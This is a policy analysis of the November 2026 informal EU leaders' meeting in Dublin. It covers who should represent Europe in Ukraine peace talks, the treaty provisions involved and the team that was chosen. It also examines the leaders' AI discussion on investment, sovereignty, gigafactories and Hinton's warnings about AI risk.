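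Britain's departure from the EU raised the question of whether a British official could speak for Europe. Britain can speak for itself, and it has a good claim to a place in talks about guarantees that its forces may have to uphold. The 27 member states can also agree a common line with London and let a British official present it. Meloni had wanted the EU to coordinate with Britain and Norway, so she was not trying to keep Britain out. But it was unclear whose instructions a British official would follow if the line changed during the talks, since the 27 have no power to instruct one and Britain has no say in the instructions they write.

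The countries nearest Russia had another complaint. By November talks seemed close, and western Europeans might conduct them. Ilves, writing the day after the Dublin meeting, told "my fellow Balts and Poles" that their representatives would go on being sidelined and their knowledge of Russia would remain suspect. Poland's inclusion in the team the leaders had chosen did not satisfy him.

Ilves had left office ten years earlier, so his essay is evidence of a grievance in the region, not of what any government argued at the meeting. It does help explain why some people saw Kallas's candidacy as more than a question of job descriptions. Estonia was under Soviet rule when she was born, and nobody else whom leaders or commentators proposed by name came from a country with that history.

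### Kallas's claim

Tageblatt reported that Kallas had apparently thought the matter settled until Meloni wrote her letter. On 12 November Kallas based her claim on the treaties, which she said were quite clear that Costa and the High Representative, the post she holds, represent Europe on security matters. She accepted that the leaders could choose differently, but said this was always a complex process. RTP reported that several leaders leaned towards her and Costa without quite saying so.

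Kallas went further the next day, saying in a remark quoted by Ilves that all the member states had agreed that "I'm the one who is representing Europe in foreign and security policies". Euronews' *Kallas says 'Russians don't want me' as EU envoy for peace talks* (2026) described this as a strong push to become the EU's special envoy.

Ilves accepts Kallas's statement that all the member states had agreed. If she meant her own appointment, that is not quite right, because the leaders chose her by majority in 2024 and Meloni voted against both her and Costa. Meloni was therefore asking for a single representative after opposing the two people with the best claim to be one. But the treaty requires only a majority, so Kallas held the office regardless of Meloni's vote.

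She had practical advantages too. Ilves points out that her term, which runs until 2029, will outlast that of any government on the team. Three of the five countries face elections in 2027. She also heads the EU's diplomatic service, so she had far more staff than Costa to prepare for long negotiations.

The most serious objection to Kallas was about what she wanted to negotiate. Novinky's *Nenechme se při jednáních lapit do ruské pasti, varuje Kallasová* (2026) reported that in Dublin she said a ceasefire must come before any discussion of Europe's security architecture, and warned against falling into a Russian trap. Ilves quotes her complaint that the talk of a new order was "diverting the attention away from where it actually should be, which is ceasefire".

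Donald Trump was talking about a broad deal on European security, and Vladimir Putin refused a general ceasefire before a full settlement. A European envoy who insisted on a ceasefire first would have rejected that agenda from the start, and might not have stayed in the talks for long.

Kallas's policy was not unusual, though. Merz had pressed Trump for a ceasefire at the White House in August 2025. Costa was as reluctant as she was to redesign European security, and said on 12 November that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel". A representative with a mandate would in any case have had to follow it, whatever her own preferences. The leaders could have told Kallas to discuss guarantees before a ceasefire if all 27 had agreed, which was doubtful.

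### Are the treaties clear?

Costa and Kallas both said that the treaties were clear, but they drew different conclusions. Costa said after the meeting that the President of the European Council represents the EU on foreign affairs and security at the level of heads of state and government, and that the President of the Commission represents it on matters within the EU's competences. His summary, as The Brussels Times reports it, includes no role for the High Representative.

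The rules are in the Treaty on European Union, as amended by the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009. The Lisbon Treaty created Costa's full-time post, greatly strengthened the one Kallas now holds, and gave both a role in representing the EU abroad.

Under Article 15(6), Costa, as President of the European Council, ensures the EU's external representation on its common foreign and security policy "at his level and in that capacity". Peace talks mainly belong to this branch of EU policy. His role is "without prejudice to the powers of the High Representative", which means it cannot reduce any powers Kallas has under other articles.

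The High Representative has broad powers. Under Article 18, she "shall conduct" the common foreign and security policy and carries it out "as mandated by the Council", the body of national ministers. Under Article 27(2), she "shall represent the Union" in this field and conduct "political dialogue with third parties on the Union's behalf". Article 27(2) does not limit her to meetings of foreign ministers.

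Costa was right about a meeting between Putin, Trump and Zelenskyy, where Article 15(6) would favour him as the EU's representative. In Abu Dhabi, however, a Putin aide led the Russian delegation, the head of an intelligence service led the Ukrainian one, and two presidential envoys mediated. None was at Costa's level, so Kallas had the better legal claim to represent the EU there. Even at a summit of presidents, the words "without prejudice" would preserve her powers. The text is closest to what she said on Thursday, when she put Costa and herself side by side. It gives less support to Costa's summary, or to her claim on Friday to be "the one".

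Dividing the work by level would, oddly, give Moscow some influence over who speaks for Europe, because Moscow chooses its own delegation. It could strengthen Costa's claim by sending Putin, or Kallas's by sending Sergey Lavrov. Rank is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Ilves cites an argument by Politico's Tim Ross that the talks were technical and therefore suited technical people. He replies that Vladimir Medinsky had come out of the Abu Dhabi talks wanting a European security system to serve as "a new Yalta and Potsdam", a reference to the 1945 conferences at which the victorious powers settled Europe's future. Officials can prepare an agreement on something that large, but they would need political instructions almost from the first day.

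Article 17(1) makes the Commission the EU's external representative, "with the exception of the common foreign and security policy" and other cases the treaties provide for. That supports a Commission role on trade, reconstruction money and much of Ukraine's preparation for membership, but offers little support for one on security guarantees. Yet the Commission was the EU institution at the preparatory meeting in Abu Dhabi, just before talks that the White House had said would focus on guarantees. Ursula von der Leyen could have resolved this fairly easily in formal terms, since the High Representative is also a vice-president of the Commission.

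Those who wanted a new envoy could use Article 33, which allows the Council to appoint a special representative with a mandate on a particular issue, as the EU has done for the dialogue between Serbia and Kosovo. Governments can appoint one by qualified majority, but Article 31(2) lets any one of them stop the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy. The matter can then go to the European Council, which must decide unanimously.

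The Article 33 procedure would have been awkward for Barroso. The Council can act only on a proposal from the High Representative, and the person it appoints works "under the authority of the High Representative". Kallas would have had to propose a former Commission president for the job she wanted, and he would then have answered to her. The leaders could have sent him without using Article 33, but then his position would have depended only on their political agreement.

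The treaties also allow for teams. Under Article 218(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council names a negotiator or "the head of the Union's negotiating team" when the EU itself is going to conclude a formal international agreement. The Ukraine talks had not reached that point, so the rule did not yet apply. Still, a team with a head and written instructions would have given both Costa, who preferred a team, and Meloni, who preferred one responsible person, most of what they wanted.

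None of these articles gives the E3 a right to represent the EU. France and Germany keep their own foreign policies, as a declaration attached to the treaties confirms, and may talk to Moscow or Washington on their own behalf. Article 32 requires each member state to consult the others before entering into any commitment "which could affect the Union's interests", which gives Meloni's complaint a legal basis. But the article does not require the other states' consent, and it does not bind Britain.

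These rules would also have been hard to enforce. The EU's Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, so Kallas could hardly have sued the leaders for sending someone else. Her concession that they could choose differently was realistic. The leaders could not legally hand the High Representative's powers to a national official by informal agreement, but they could decline to use her and leave her to object.

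Choosing a representative would not have settled what instructions to give them, and a representative cannot express a position that the 27 governments have not agreed. In its June conclusions, the European Council (2026) claimed for the EU the right to decide on "matters of its competence or affecting its security". On a generous reading, that covers nearly everything in a peace agreement, including the guarantees that Costa assigned to the coalition of the willing. The conclusions claimed a say for the EU, but the leaders still had to agree on a position.

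### Should Russia's objection count?

"Russians do not want me," Kallas said on the day of the meeting. Russia had put her on a wanted list in 2024, when she was prime minister of Estonia, over the removal of Soviet monuments. The day before the meeting, she had asked why Europeans should care what the Russians said about Europe's representatives when Europeans did not comment on Russia's. She argued that each side should be free to choose its own.

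Ukraine's experience supports her. Zelenskyy had complained about Medinsky, but the Ukrainians still negotiated with him. Ilves adds that Medinsky co-wrote Russia's state history textbook and once claimed that Russians have an extra chromosome. It is hard to see why Kyiv should have to accept Medinsky if Moscow could refuse Kallas.

A Russian veto would also do lasting damage, because Moscow would presumably approve the Europeans from whom it expected to gain the most, and future candidates would learn to avoid offending it. In Ilves's caricature of the western European position, Russia wants "the ones who take its demands seriously".

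Ukraine, however, had to deal with whomever Russia sent, because Russia was occupying its territory. Russia had no comparable need to meet the Europeans, who were asking to join talks it was already holding without them. Even the hint that Putin might admit them had come from Washington. A government can therefore think that Moscow has no right to reject Kallas and still expect it to.

Meloni had reasoned partly in this way in June, when she suggested that Russia would more readily accept an envoy from a small country. But Kallas is from Estonia, so coming from a small country was clearly not enough to make an envoy acceptable. The Europeans also could not be sure of getting anything in return for dropping her, because Lavrov had said in June that the EU could not be an impartial broker, an objection that would apply to any representative it sent.

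It is harder to tell how much Moscow's dislike of Kallas influenced the governments. Keating wrote before the meeting that Berlin and Paris were blocking her, which fits Merz's and Macron's defence of their own places in the talks. Keating's later claim, that the leaders had refused to let her do her job because she was too anti-Russian, is less certain. Both men had a reason to resist any single EU representative, whatever the Kremlin thought of the person. In June Merz had been just as unwilling to give a larger role to Costa, whose chief of staff had no trouble contacting Moscow.

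## What did the leaders settle on 13 November, and did it hold?

The leaders agreed on a team and declined to appoint a single envoy. António Costa said after the meeting that the EU's institutions and the E5 would together form Europe's negotiating team, according to *E5 und EU sollen Europa bei Ukraine-Gesprächen vertreten* (News.at, 2026), a report from the Austrian agency APA. Ursula von der Leyen said these institutions were the European Council and the Commission. "We decide on who represents us, and that's what we've done today," she said, according to Xinhua.

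By early December the five countries and the EU were meeting the Americans and the Ukrainians about once a week. They had still not met the Russians, and the Kremlin said it did not know which Europeans would be worth talking to.

### A team without names

Barigazzi and von der Burchard (2026), who covered the meeting for Politico, called the outcome a classic European compromise. They reported that national security officials from France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland would take the national seats, alongside representatives of the Commission and the European Council.

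National security advisers usually work directly for a president, prime minister or chancellor, so they can get that leader's decision quickly. They were also a reasonable match for the people they hoped to meet, since Russia, Ukraine and the United States had all sent aides, officials or envoys to Abu Dhabi. But choosing them left out the foreign ministers. This was a setback for Kaja Kallas, who chairs the meetings of EU foreign ministers and had offered earlier that Friday to do the job with them.

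Costa compared the team with the small groups that the Americans and Ukrainians already used. He pointed out that Donald Trump had also given the job to two people, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. The comparison is a bit generous, because Witkoff and Kushner answer to one president. A European team with one person per participant would have seven members answering to five governments and two institutions, and they would have to agree among themselves before responding to anything new from the Russians.

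Europe had not yet chosen the diplomats when it announced the team. The Brussels Times reported that evening that they were still unnamed, though the headline of the Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Europe to send a diplomat team to Ukraine talks* (2026), could suggest otherwise.

This gap was small for the five countries, whose leaders already had advisers doing this work, but larger for the EU. Costa could go himself or send his chief of staff, Pedro Lourtie, whose calls to the Kremlin had caused the quarrel in June. Von der Leyen could send Björn Seibert, who had represented the EU in earlier preparatory talks. Costa and von der Leyen also did not say who would lead the team, which would matter if its seven members disagreed in front of Vladimir Putin's negotiators.

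The lack of a mandate was a bigger omission. Costa had divided the subjects between Ukraine, the EU and the coalition of the willing, but this did not establish what the negotiators could offer or refuse. The announcement did not specify, for example, whether the team could trade an early end to some sanctions for stronger guarantees. The 27 governments would have had to agree on that before anybody in the team could raise the idea with Moscow.

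Kallas's position was unclear for much of the evening. Euronews' *EU leaders bring Italy and Poland into Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that she was still fighting for a place on the team shortly before eight o'clock, Brussels time. About an hour later, the headline of the Italian version, Euronews' *Negoziati Ucraina, l'Ue non sceglie un inviato ma una squadra* (2026), said she had been left out. Costa's phrase "EU institutions" could have included her, but von der Leyen's list did not. Von der Leyen could still have sent her as a vice-president of the Commission, but nobody announced such a plan.

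Euronews also counted NATO as part of the team, which neither Costa nor von der Leyen did. Euronews was probably going by who took part in the meetings rather than by the team as announced. NATO officials had attended the preparatory meeting in Abu Dhabi and would attend the one on 4 December, but the 27 EU leaders had no power to put NATO on a team.

### Agreement, proposal or neither?

Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the leaders decided anything. The headline of *Informeller EU-Gipfel in Dublin* (Bonse, 2026), a report in the German newspaper taz, was that the EU countries had failed to put together a negotiating team. Bonse wrote that it was still unclear who would sit at the negotiating table and that the details would follow in the coming weeks. He added that the Europeans were setting new conditions, which could complicate negotiations with Washington and Moscow.

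Timing mostly explains the headline. taz published the article at 17:36, and APA's report of Costa's announcement appeared at 18:48. Bonse was wrong about the team, or just early, but right about the rest, because the announcement did not name anyone either. The next day, The Irish Times' *EU leaders talk it out in Dublin* (2026) still listed who would represent Europe among the outstanding issues, even though its journalists had known about the team since the evening before.

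The other discrepancy is harder to explain by timing. Costa had spoken of an agreement, and of a team that would negotiate. According to EconoTimes, the European Council's own summary of the meeting called the line-up a proposal and said the group's task was to help organise the EU's contribution, in cooperation with all member states.

An informal meeting has no negotiated conclusions, so this summary is the closest thing to an official record and its wording deserves some weight. Helping to organise a contribution is much less than negotiating for Europe. The mention of all member states also looks like a concession to the 23 governments outside the E5, which had no reason to let five countries, one of them outside the EU, make commitments for them.

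"Proposal" could mean two things here. The leaders may have agreed on the team among themselves and then proposed it to the Americans, Ukrainians and Russians, who would have to admit it to the talks. In that case Costa's account is consistent with the summary. Or some leaders may have seen the line-up as a draft they could reopen later. Von der Leyen described a joint decision by "27 sovereign countries" and the institutions, which counts against the second reading, though she had an interest in making the day look decisive. The governments also went on to use exactly this line-up, which makes it less likely that they saw it as a draft.

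So there was a political agreement on which governments and institutions would take part, and no agreement in public on much else.

*Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) cites the Brussels news site EUobserver for the view that the leaders had largely formalised an existing arrangement and left open the question of a single envoy. The title of the European Council's *Statement on today's meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026) supports the first point, because its list of participants includes all of the five countries except Poland. Polish officials had also joined the E3 on one earlier occasion.

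Formalising the arrangement still helped Italy and Poland. Before Dublin, they took part when others invited them. Afterwards, they could point to an announcement by the President of the European Council if they were left out.

### Who got what they wanted?

Poland gained the most compared with its position three days earlier. It also gave the team one member from the EU's eastern flank, though this did not satisfy Ilves.

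In her letter, Giorgia Meloni had asked for a single representative with a mandate and denied wanting a seat for Italy. She got the seat, but no single representative and no published mandate. If her denial was sincere, she failed on both requests, but she did well if Italy mainly wanted to stop France, Germany and Britain from settling matters without it.

The compromise also left unresolved her objection to commitments made without a mandate. This was no longer much of a problem for Italy, now that an Italian was on the team. But Belgium was still outside it, as was Spain, which has more inhabitants than Poland, and either government could have sent Costa much the same letter.

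Friedrich Merz was still arguing for a narrower format of Germany, France and Britain on the morning of the meeting, Politico reported, but Italy and Poland were added. He and Emmanuel Macron kept their places and the method that had made the E3 quick, in which advisers report straight to their own leaders, and neither had to accept instructions from Brussels. Adding two countries was a fairly small concession for governments defending an existing position.

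Britain also did well, because the leaders put it on Europe's team at Friday's meeting even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had no seat there. He had been in Dublin on Thursday for the European Political Community.

Costa got more or less the team he had asked for, with several people delivering a common line and his own institution among them. The choice of institutions also matched his reading of the treaties. The smaller countries that had suggested him as envoy did less well. The closest that Luxembourg or Portugal comes to having someone on the team is the European Council's representative, who works for a president who answers to all 27 leaders.

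Kallas claimed the envoy's job on the day but lost out when the leaders announced a team without mentioning her. Keating, a columnist who had argued for her, declared EU foreign policy dead. That seems too strong, since the large states have always acted independently when it suited them, but it is hard to think of a clearer case of leaders passing over the office they had created for the purpose.

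The European leaders partly met one of Volodymyr Zelenskyy's two requests. On Thursday he had told them that the Abu Dhabi talks were "serious, not empty" and urged them to secure a regular place in negotiations that affected their security, Zhao and colleagues report. They now had a team ready to take that place. He had also wanted the role to go to one person, ideally, but the team had at least seven members.

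### Shenzhen

The leaders had hurried partly because Trump and Putin were due to meet in China. Some European politicians feared another Yalta, a deal made without the countries it would affect. According to Politico, Merz said in Dublin that his message to Washington was to avoid surprises and stay on the same side as Europe and Ukraine.

There was no such deal, at least in public. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for about 80 minutes on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, their first three-way meeting. In a four-point "Declaration toward Peace", they promised cooperation on energy and a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no targets for cutting weapons and did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump, Xi and Putin end summit without Ukraine or Iran deal*).

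Trump and Putin also met separately. They talked mainly about Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Trump discusses Ukraine during meeting with ‘my friend’ Putin in China* (2026). They made no joint statement to the press afterwards, according to the Kremlin's account in RBC-Ukraine's *У Кремлі розповіли подробиці зустрічі Трампа і Путіна в Шеньчжені* (2026). Analysts in AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) thought the day had shown the limits of Trump's reliance on personal relations with other leaders.

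The lack of a joint statement from Shenzhen was a relief for the Europeans, but offers could still have been made there, and no European was in the room to hear them. In hindsight, the leaders in Dublin could have waited for the regular summit two weeks later without missing a negotiation. But they could not have known that on 13 November, and if a deal had been reached in Shenzhen, a team announced afterwards would have been worth very little.

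### Two weeks of waiting for Moscow

The leaders could first put names and instructions into formal conclusions at their regular summit on 26 and 27 November, where Costa had already reserved time for Ukraine's finances. If they also chose a negotiator there, the Kremlin did not acknowledge it. On 1 December Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, told journalists that Europe had so far offered Russia nobody as a negotiator, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Песков: Европа пока никого не предлагает России в качестве переговорщика* (2026).

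Peskov's complaint was accurate if he meant a named person. But Moscow had known for more than two weeks which five countries and two institutions wanted to take part, and could have replied to that.

Russia had seemed more forthcoming in mid-November. After the Abu Dhabi round, Witkoff said the Russians had agreed to include Europeans in future meetings, according to the Ukrainian news digest *Україна, ЄС, НАТО та E5 узгодили позицію для переговорів із Росією* (h.ua, 2026). The Kremlin qualified this almost at once and kept adding conditions. On 30 November Sergey Lavrov wrote in a Russian publication that Moscow was willing to receive European representatives for consultations on Ukraine. He said they would have to make their position and aims clear, and that Russia would not pause its military operation during negotiations. *欧洲集体表态* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports both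 his article and Peskov's remarks.

Putin was more specific, saying that Moscow had used diplomatic channels to invite representatives of France, Germany and Britain to set out their positions. ANNA News's *ЕС, НАТО и Украина сообщили о готовности к переговорам с Россией* reports his remarks. The outlet is pro-Russian and unreliable on European motives, but probably fairly reliable on what Putin said.

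If the report is right, Russia had invited the E3, the format the EU leaders had just widened. Accepting would have excluded Italy, Poland and the EU's institutions, and revived Meloni's old complaint within weeks. It would also have meant discussing Ukraine in Moscow, possibly without Ukrainians. Declining let the Kremlin say that the Europeans did not want to explain themselves. On 5 December, Peskov said that none of them had confirmed they were ready to come, RIA Novosti reported.

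Moscow may simply have preferred to start with the three strongest military powers in western Europe, but the invitation would have divided the team either way.

### The meeting of 4 December

The team's clearest appearance so far was on Friday 4 December, in a video meeting with the Americans. The participants matched what Politico had reported from Dublin three weeks earlier. National security advisers from all five countries took part, along with senior EU and NATO representatives and the Ukrainian negotiators. Witkoff, Kushner and General Alexus Grynkewich represented the United States. Kushner described it as a weekly session, according to h.ua.

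In a joint statement afterwards, the Europeans, NATO and Ukraine declared themselves "fully aligned and fully prepared" for peace talks with Russia (British Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026). They wanted envoys from Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe to start talks as soon as possible, and they called on Russia to agree on a date.

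This is the closest thing to a common mandate that the team has published, but it contains only one firm requirement. The signatories said that security guarantees after the war were essential to a settlement, but not what they would accept on territory, sanctions or the frozen money.

They also did not ask for a ceasefire first, which Kallas had insisted on in Dublin. They wanted talks on "all relevant questions" under a structured agenda, which is broad enough to include Europe's future security order, a subject Trump and the Russians wanted to discuss. The text is short and several governments had to approve it, so its wording may not mean much, but a team led by Kallas would have found it harder to sign.

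ANNA News concludes the opposite, arguing that the Europeans' refusal to discuss a new security architecture remained the main obstacle to a common position with Washington. It notes that Kushner listed the subject among those under discussion, with Russia's interests in mind, while the Europeans wrote only of security for the Euro-Atlantic area. Washington and the Europeans may well differ in emphasis here, but the statement contains no refusal to discuss the subject.

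The German government's press service first published the text as a statement by the E5, the United States, NATO, the EU and Ukraine, then removed the United States from the title and called the original an error. The European Council's *Statement by the EU, E5, NATO and Ukraine* (2026) also omits the United States. ANNA News takes the change as proof that the Europeans had failed to agree a text with Washington.

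The German explanation is more plausible than it sounds. The signatories thank "President Trump and his team" for their hard work, which would be strange for the Americans to sign. But the United States still did not sign the demand that Russia set a date, and the Russians will have noticed.

Washington accepted the team in practice. Trump's two envoys met it regularly and prepared for talks with it. Kushner, who had joked in November about Europe's inability to find one person, now wrote that coordinating such a large negotiating group was never easy. He also said that the teams were working intensively to enter multilateral talks with a well-defined position. He seems to have still preferred a single envoy but decided to work with the team.

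### No answer by 5 December

The Kremlin responded the next day. RIA Novosti reported Peskov as saying that Europe's position on a settlement had to become clear before the format of the talks could change, and that Putin would decide on European participation. According to h.ua, Moscow had not yet determined which European representatives would make for a productive dialogue, and Peskov thought talks with the Europeans might be futile.

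This was much the same condition as on 13 November. Since then the Europeans had chosen a team and offered to send envoys. They had not spelled out their terms, so Peskov was partly right, though negotiators seldom publish their terms before the other side has agreed to talks. It is unclear whether a fuller statement would have changed anything, because the Kremlin had attached a condition to European participation every time the subject had come up since June.

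Russia's relations with Britain and France, two of the five countries, were also getting worse. A little-known source had published a purported transcript of a phone call between Burnham and Macron, and Russian media spread it widely. On 4 December the Russian foreign ministry summoned the British and French ambassadors. According to Moscow, the text contained threats against Kaliningrad and occupied Crimea, and showed that London and Paris wanted Ukraine to keep fighting for several more years. Both governments called it a crude forgery. h.ua notes that its origin is unknown and that even some pro-Kremlin outlets doubted it. The Kremlin nevertheless cited it as an indication of the mood of some European leaders. Britain and France were two of the three countries that Putin had reportedly invited to Moscow.

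Merz said in Dublin that Europeans would be represented in concrete peace talks within weeks. By 5 December, the November round in Abu Dhabi was still the most recent to include Russia, and the Europeans had taken part only in the meeting before it. There was no date for another round.

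## What did the leaders discuss and announce on artificial intelligence?

António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen said the leaders agreed that Europe should use AI more widely, depend less on foreign suppliers and invest far more to achieve both. The leaders took no binding decisions on AI, as expected at an informal meeting. Von der Leyen gave a new estimate of the cost, €500 billion or more. Most of the other announcements restated existing plans or set dates for more discussion.

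Both guests spoke as planned. Costa and von der Leyen, who both had reasons to present the day as productive, then described the talks at a press conference. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* reports on the press conference in some detail.

### Mensch's €260 billion

Politico reported that Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI urged the leaders to redirect part of the €260 billion that Europe spends on foreign technology into European infrastructure, research and development. He thought the EU had a solid base for building its own AI, but needed speed, funding and close cooperation between its member states.

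Microsoft had just repaired a worldwide software failure, which made the subject topical. But the failure was rather weak evidence for Mensch's case, since a European supplier can have an outage too. Washington's order in June cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models supports his case better, because a European supplier would not have had to obey it.

Companies and public bodies across Europe each decide how to spend their share of the €260 billion, which is most likely a yearly figure. They have often organised their work around the products they buy, and many would lose time and money by switching. Some of the redirected money would still leave Europe, because Mistral depends on American chips. Even so, redirecting a tenth of the total would bring European suppliers €26 billion in sales without requiring new money from government budgets.

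Emmanuel Macron focused on the part of this spending that governments control. He wrote on X that Europeans who wanted their companies to grow at home should give them their first big contracts there, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), a report from the Austrian agency APA. He thought Europe had everything it needed to stay competitive but had to act immediately. Politico quotes him as saying that Europeans could not hand their independence to someone else and had to build it in their own countries.

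A first government contract can help a young company a great deal by bringing steady income and reassuring other customers. But a preference for European AI might leave public offices with weaker tools than American companies sell. The EU has also agreed, under a World Trade Organization agreement, to open much of its public procurement to American and other foreign companies, so governments cannot simply reserve contracts for European ones. Because Mistral is based in Paris, such a preference would for now benefit France most.

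Ireland has different interests because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Irish government has argued that a more resilient Europe must not shut out its partners. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) quotes Niamh Smyth, Ireland's AI minister, on "remaining open to international cooperation and the trusted partners" behind the country's success. She said this in 2025, before Washington's June order, but Ireland's economy depends on these American companies as much now as it did then. The leaders in Dublin could therefore all support "sovereignty" without agreeing whether it meant buying less from the United States.

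### Using AI and building it

Costa called for faster adoption of AI, fewer critical dependencies and more public and private investment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He expected AI to raise productivity and improve public services. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) also reports his view that Europe could lead, and be "sovereign", in "key areas" of the value chain for AI, which is everything that goes into an AI service, from energy and chips to the finished model. Limiting the goal to "key areas" is probably realistic, since Europe is far from able to supply the whole chain itself.

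The first two of Costa's aims conflict in the short run. Most of the strongest models are American, so a Portuguese manufacturer that starts using AI tomorrow will probably pay an American supplier. If thousands of companies do the same, Europe will become both more productive and more dependent on American suppliers. The leaders could reduce the conflict by supporting European suppliers while adoption spreads, but those suppliers would need years to catch up, and European companies are buying AI now.

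Von der Leyen was fairly confident about AI adoption. She said that 37% of European companies used AI and that in Finland the figure was 66%, more than double the American one, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a report from the Danish agency Ritzau. She seems to have been comparing the United States with Finland, which would put the American figure below 33% and therefore below the European average too. The comparison needs some caution because surveys differ a good deal in which companies they cover and what they count as using AI. She added that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States but that many of them cannot get the money to grow.

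She thought Europe's best chance in AI was in manufacturing. European manufacturers hold large amounts of high-quality data about how their machines and processes work, and developers could use it to build AI for industry. Anadolu reported that she wanted to take AI "from the screen into the real world". This plan does not require a European company to build the world's best general-purpose model.

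In September, von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), which quotes the remark, calls this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence.

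In Dublin she partly reversed her position, listing the most advanced AI models, along with chips and computing power, among the areas where Europe lacked large investments. The two positions are compatible if she wants European models good enough to fall back on, without expecting them to be the best. But even these would be very expensive, because a model only slightly behind the best needs much of the same computing power.

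The steering note prepared for the leaders suggested why Europe had not already spent the money. According to the note, as reported by EconoTimes, European investors had yet to match some of the large, high-risk investments that AI needs, and investors from outside the EU often made them instead. Von der Leyen's remedies were the Scaleup Europe Fund, which invests in growing companies, and the Savings and Investments Union, a plan to join up Europe's national capital markets so that more household savings reach businesses. The EU has been trying to join up those markets since 2015, so the plan is unlikely to work quickly.

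Costa put more emphasis on public money, saying that the EU's next long-term budget, and the proposed European Competitiveness Fund within it, would play a decisive role. Leaders had received nearly the same statement about the budget in the steering note before the discussion, and Costa repeated it afterwards. His position also connected the AI discussion to the unresolved budget dispute.

### Hinton and the risks

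Geoffrey Hinton gave the leaders a talk on safety, which APA reported without quoting from it. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and has since argued that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and escape their control. He has also said that AI companies should devote far more of their computing power to safety research, perhaps a third. He very likely told the leaders something similar.

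What Costa and Micheál Martin said afterwards suggests some of the leaders' response. According to B.T., Martin thought that Europe was in a strong position to produce the necessary regulation. Costa said that public trust required clear oversight of AI's risks, and that no AI strategy could succeed without trust. He wanted the EU to use its experience of regulation to shape global standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

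Martin had a fair point about legislation, since the EU passed the AI Act when few other governments had a comparable law. But the Act mainly covers companies that offer their systems in Europe. A company that trains a dangerous model in California and uses it only there is largely beyond the EU's reach, even though an accident with the model could affect Europeans. Costa recognised this problem in calling for global standards. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI among the meeting's subjects, though Costa announced no new agreement or institution for it.

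Costa mostly treated safety as a way to get people to accept AI. That is a reasonable concern for a politician who wants companies and hospitals to use it, but Hinton's concern is the risk of losing control of AI. Public trust in a system doesn't show whether it is safe. If Hinton is right, governments need ways to find out what advanced systems can do and to stop their development if necessary, whatever the public thinks of them.

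Von der Leyen's September plan was more ambitious on AI safety than anything she or Costa is reported to have announced in Dublin. She had called for Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or manage the development of the most advanced models, and said she would bring leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks. In Anadolu's account of the Dublin press conference, she named clear rules that create trust as one of her priorities but did not mention the meeting with the companies.

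The leaders also discussed jobs. Costa said the EU needed to assess how AI affects the labour market and Europe's ability to sustain its social model. European countries pay for much of their health care, pensions and unemployment insurance from taxes and contributions on wages, so if AI replaced many workers, governments would collect less money just as more people needed support. Costa did not estimate how likely this was or propose any measures, but he reserved time for the subject in 2027.

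### The announcements

Costa and von der Leyen made most of the announcements at the press conference, and Macron made one on X.

| Announcement | New in Dublin? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI gigafactories, about €30 billion | No, both figures date from July | In planning on 13 November |
| At least €500 billion of investment | Yes, a new Commission estimate | A stated need, with no adopted target |
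| Proposal for financing technological sovereignty | Apparently yes | Promised for the leaders' "next meeting" |
| Plans for five industries | Partly, as the Commission already had a wider strategy | First plans due around 27 November |
| Another leaders' discussion of AI | Apparently yes | 5 February 2027, in Alden Biesen, Belgium |
| AI's effects on society as a central theme of the Social Summit | Apparently yes | 2027 |
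| "Tech Creators" meeting of European technology leaders | Yes, from France and the Netherlands | Called for 2 December in Paris |

The gigafactories were the oldest item. Von der Leyen included them in InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI that she announced at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. Stanciuc puts the gigafactories' share at €20 billion. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build seven of them, Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

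ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), from the same day, says that the EU planned to invest €10 billion in the seven centres. The scheme as a whole sought up to €30 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026). The other €20 billion would presumably come from private investors and national governments. The €30 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin was therefore the most she hoped to attract, and only about a third of it was EU money.

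She was careful to say only that seven gigafactories were "in planning" and that the EU could mobilise about €30 billion for them. This is consistent with Stanciuc's report that morning that the plan had yet to take off and that delays and funding problems had been accumulating for months. The plan was 21 months old, and the leaders did nothing in Dublin to end the budget fight that was holding it up. A listener who heard only the two figures could easily have thought that the EU was about to start building.

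Von der Leyen pointed out that researchers and start-ups can already use public supercomputers through 19 smaller European centres, called AI factories. The gigafactories are meant to extend this network.

The €500 billion figure was new, but reports differed on what it covered. Ritzau presented it as the investment needed in computing power. APA added the development of Europe's own top models, and Xinhua connected it with technological sovereignty in general. By the end of the month, NewsIreland.EU was also including mining for chip minerals and a large supply of energy. None of these reports gives a spending period. Needing €500 billion for computing power alone over four years would be much more alarming than needing the same sum for mines, energy and chips over fifteen.

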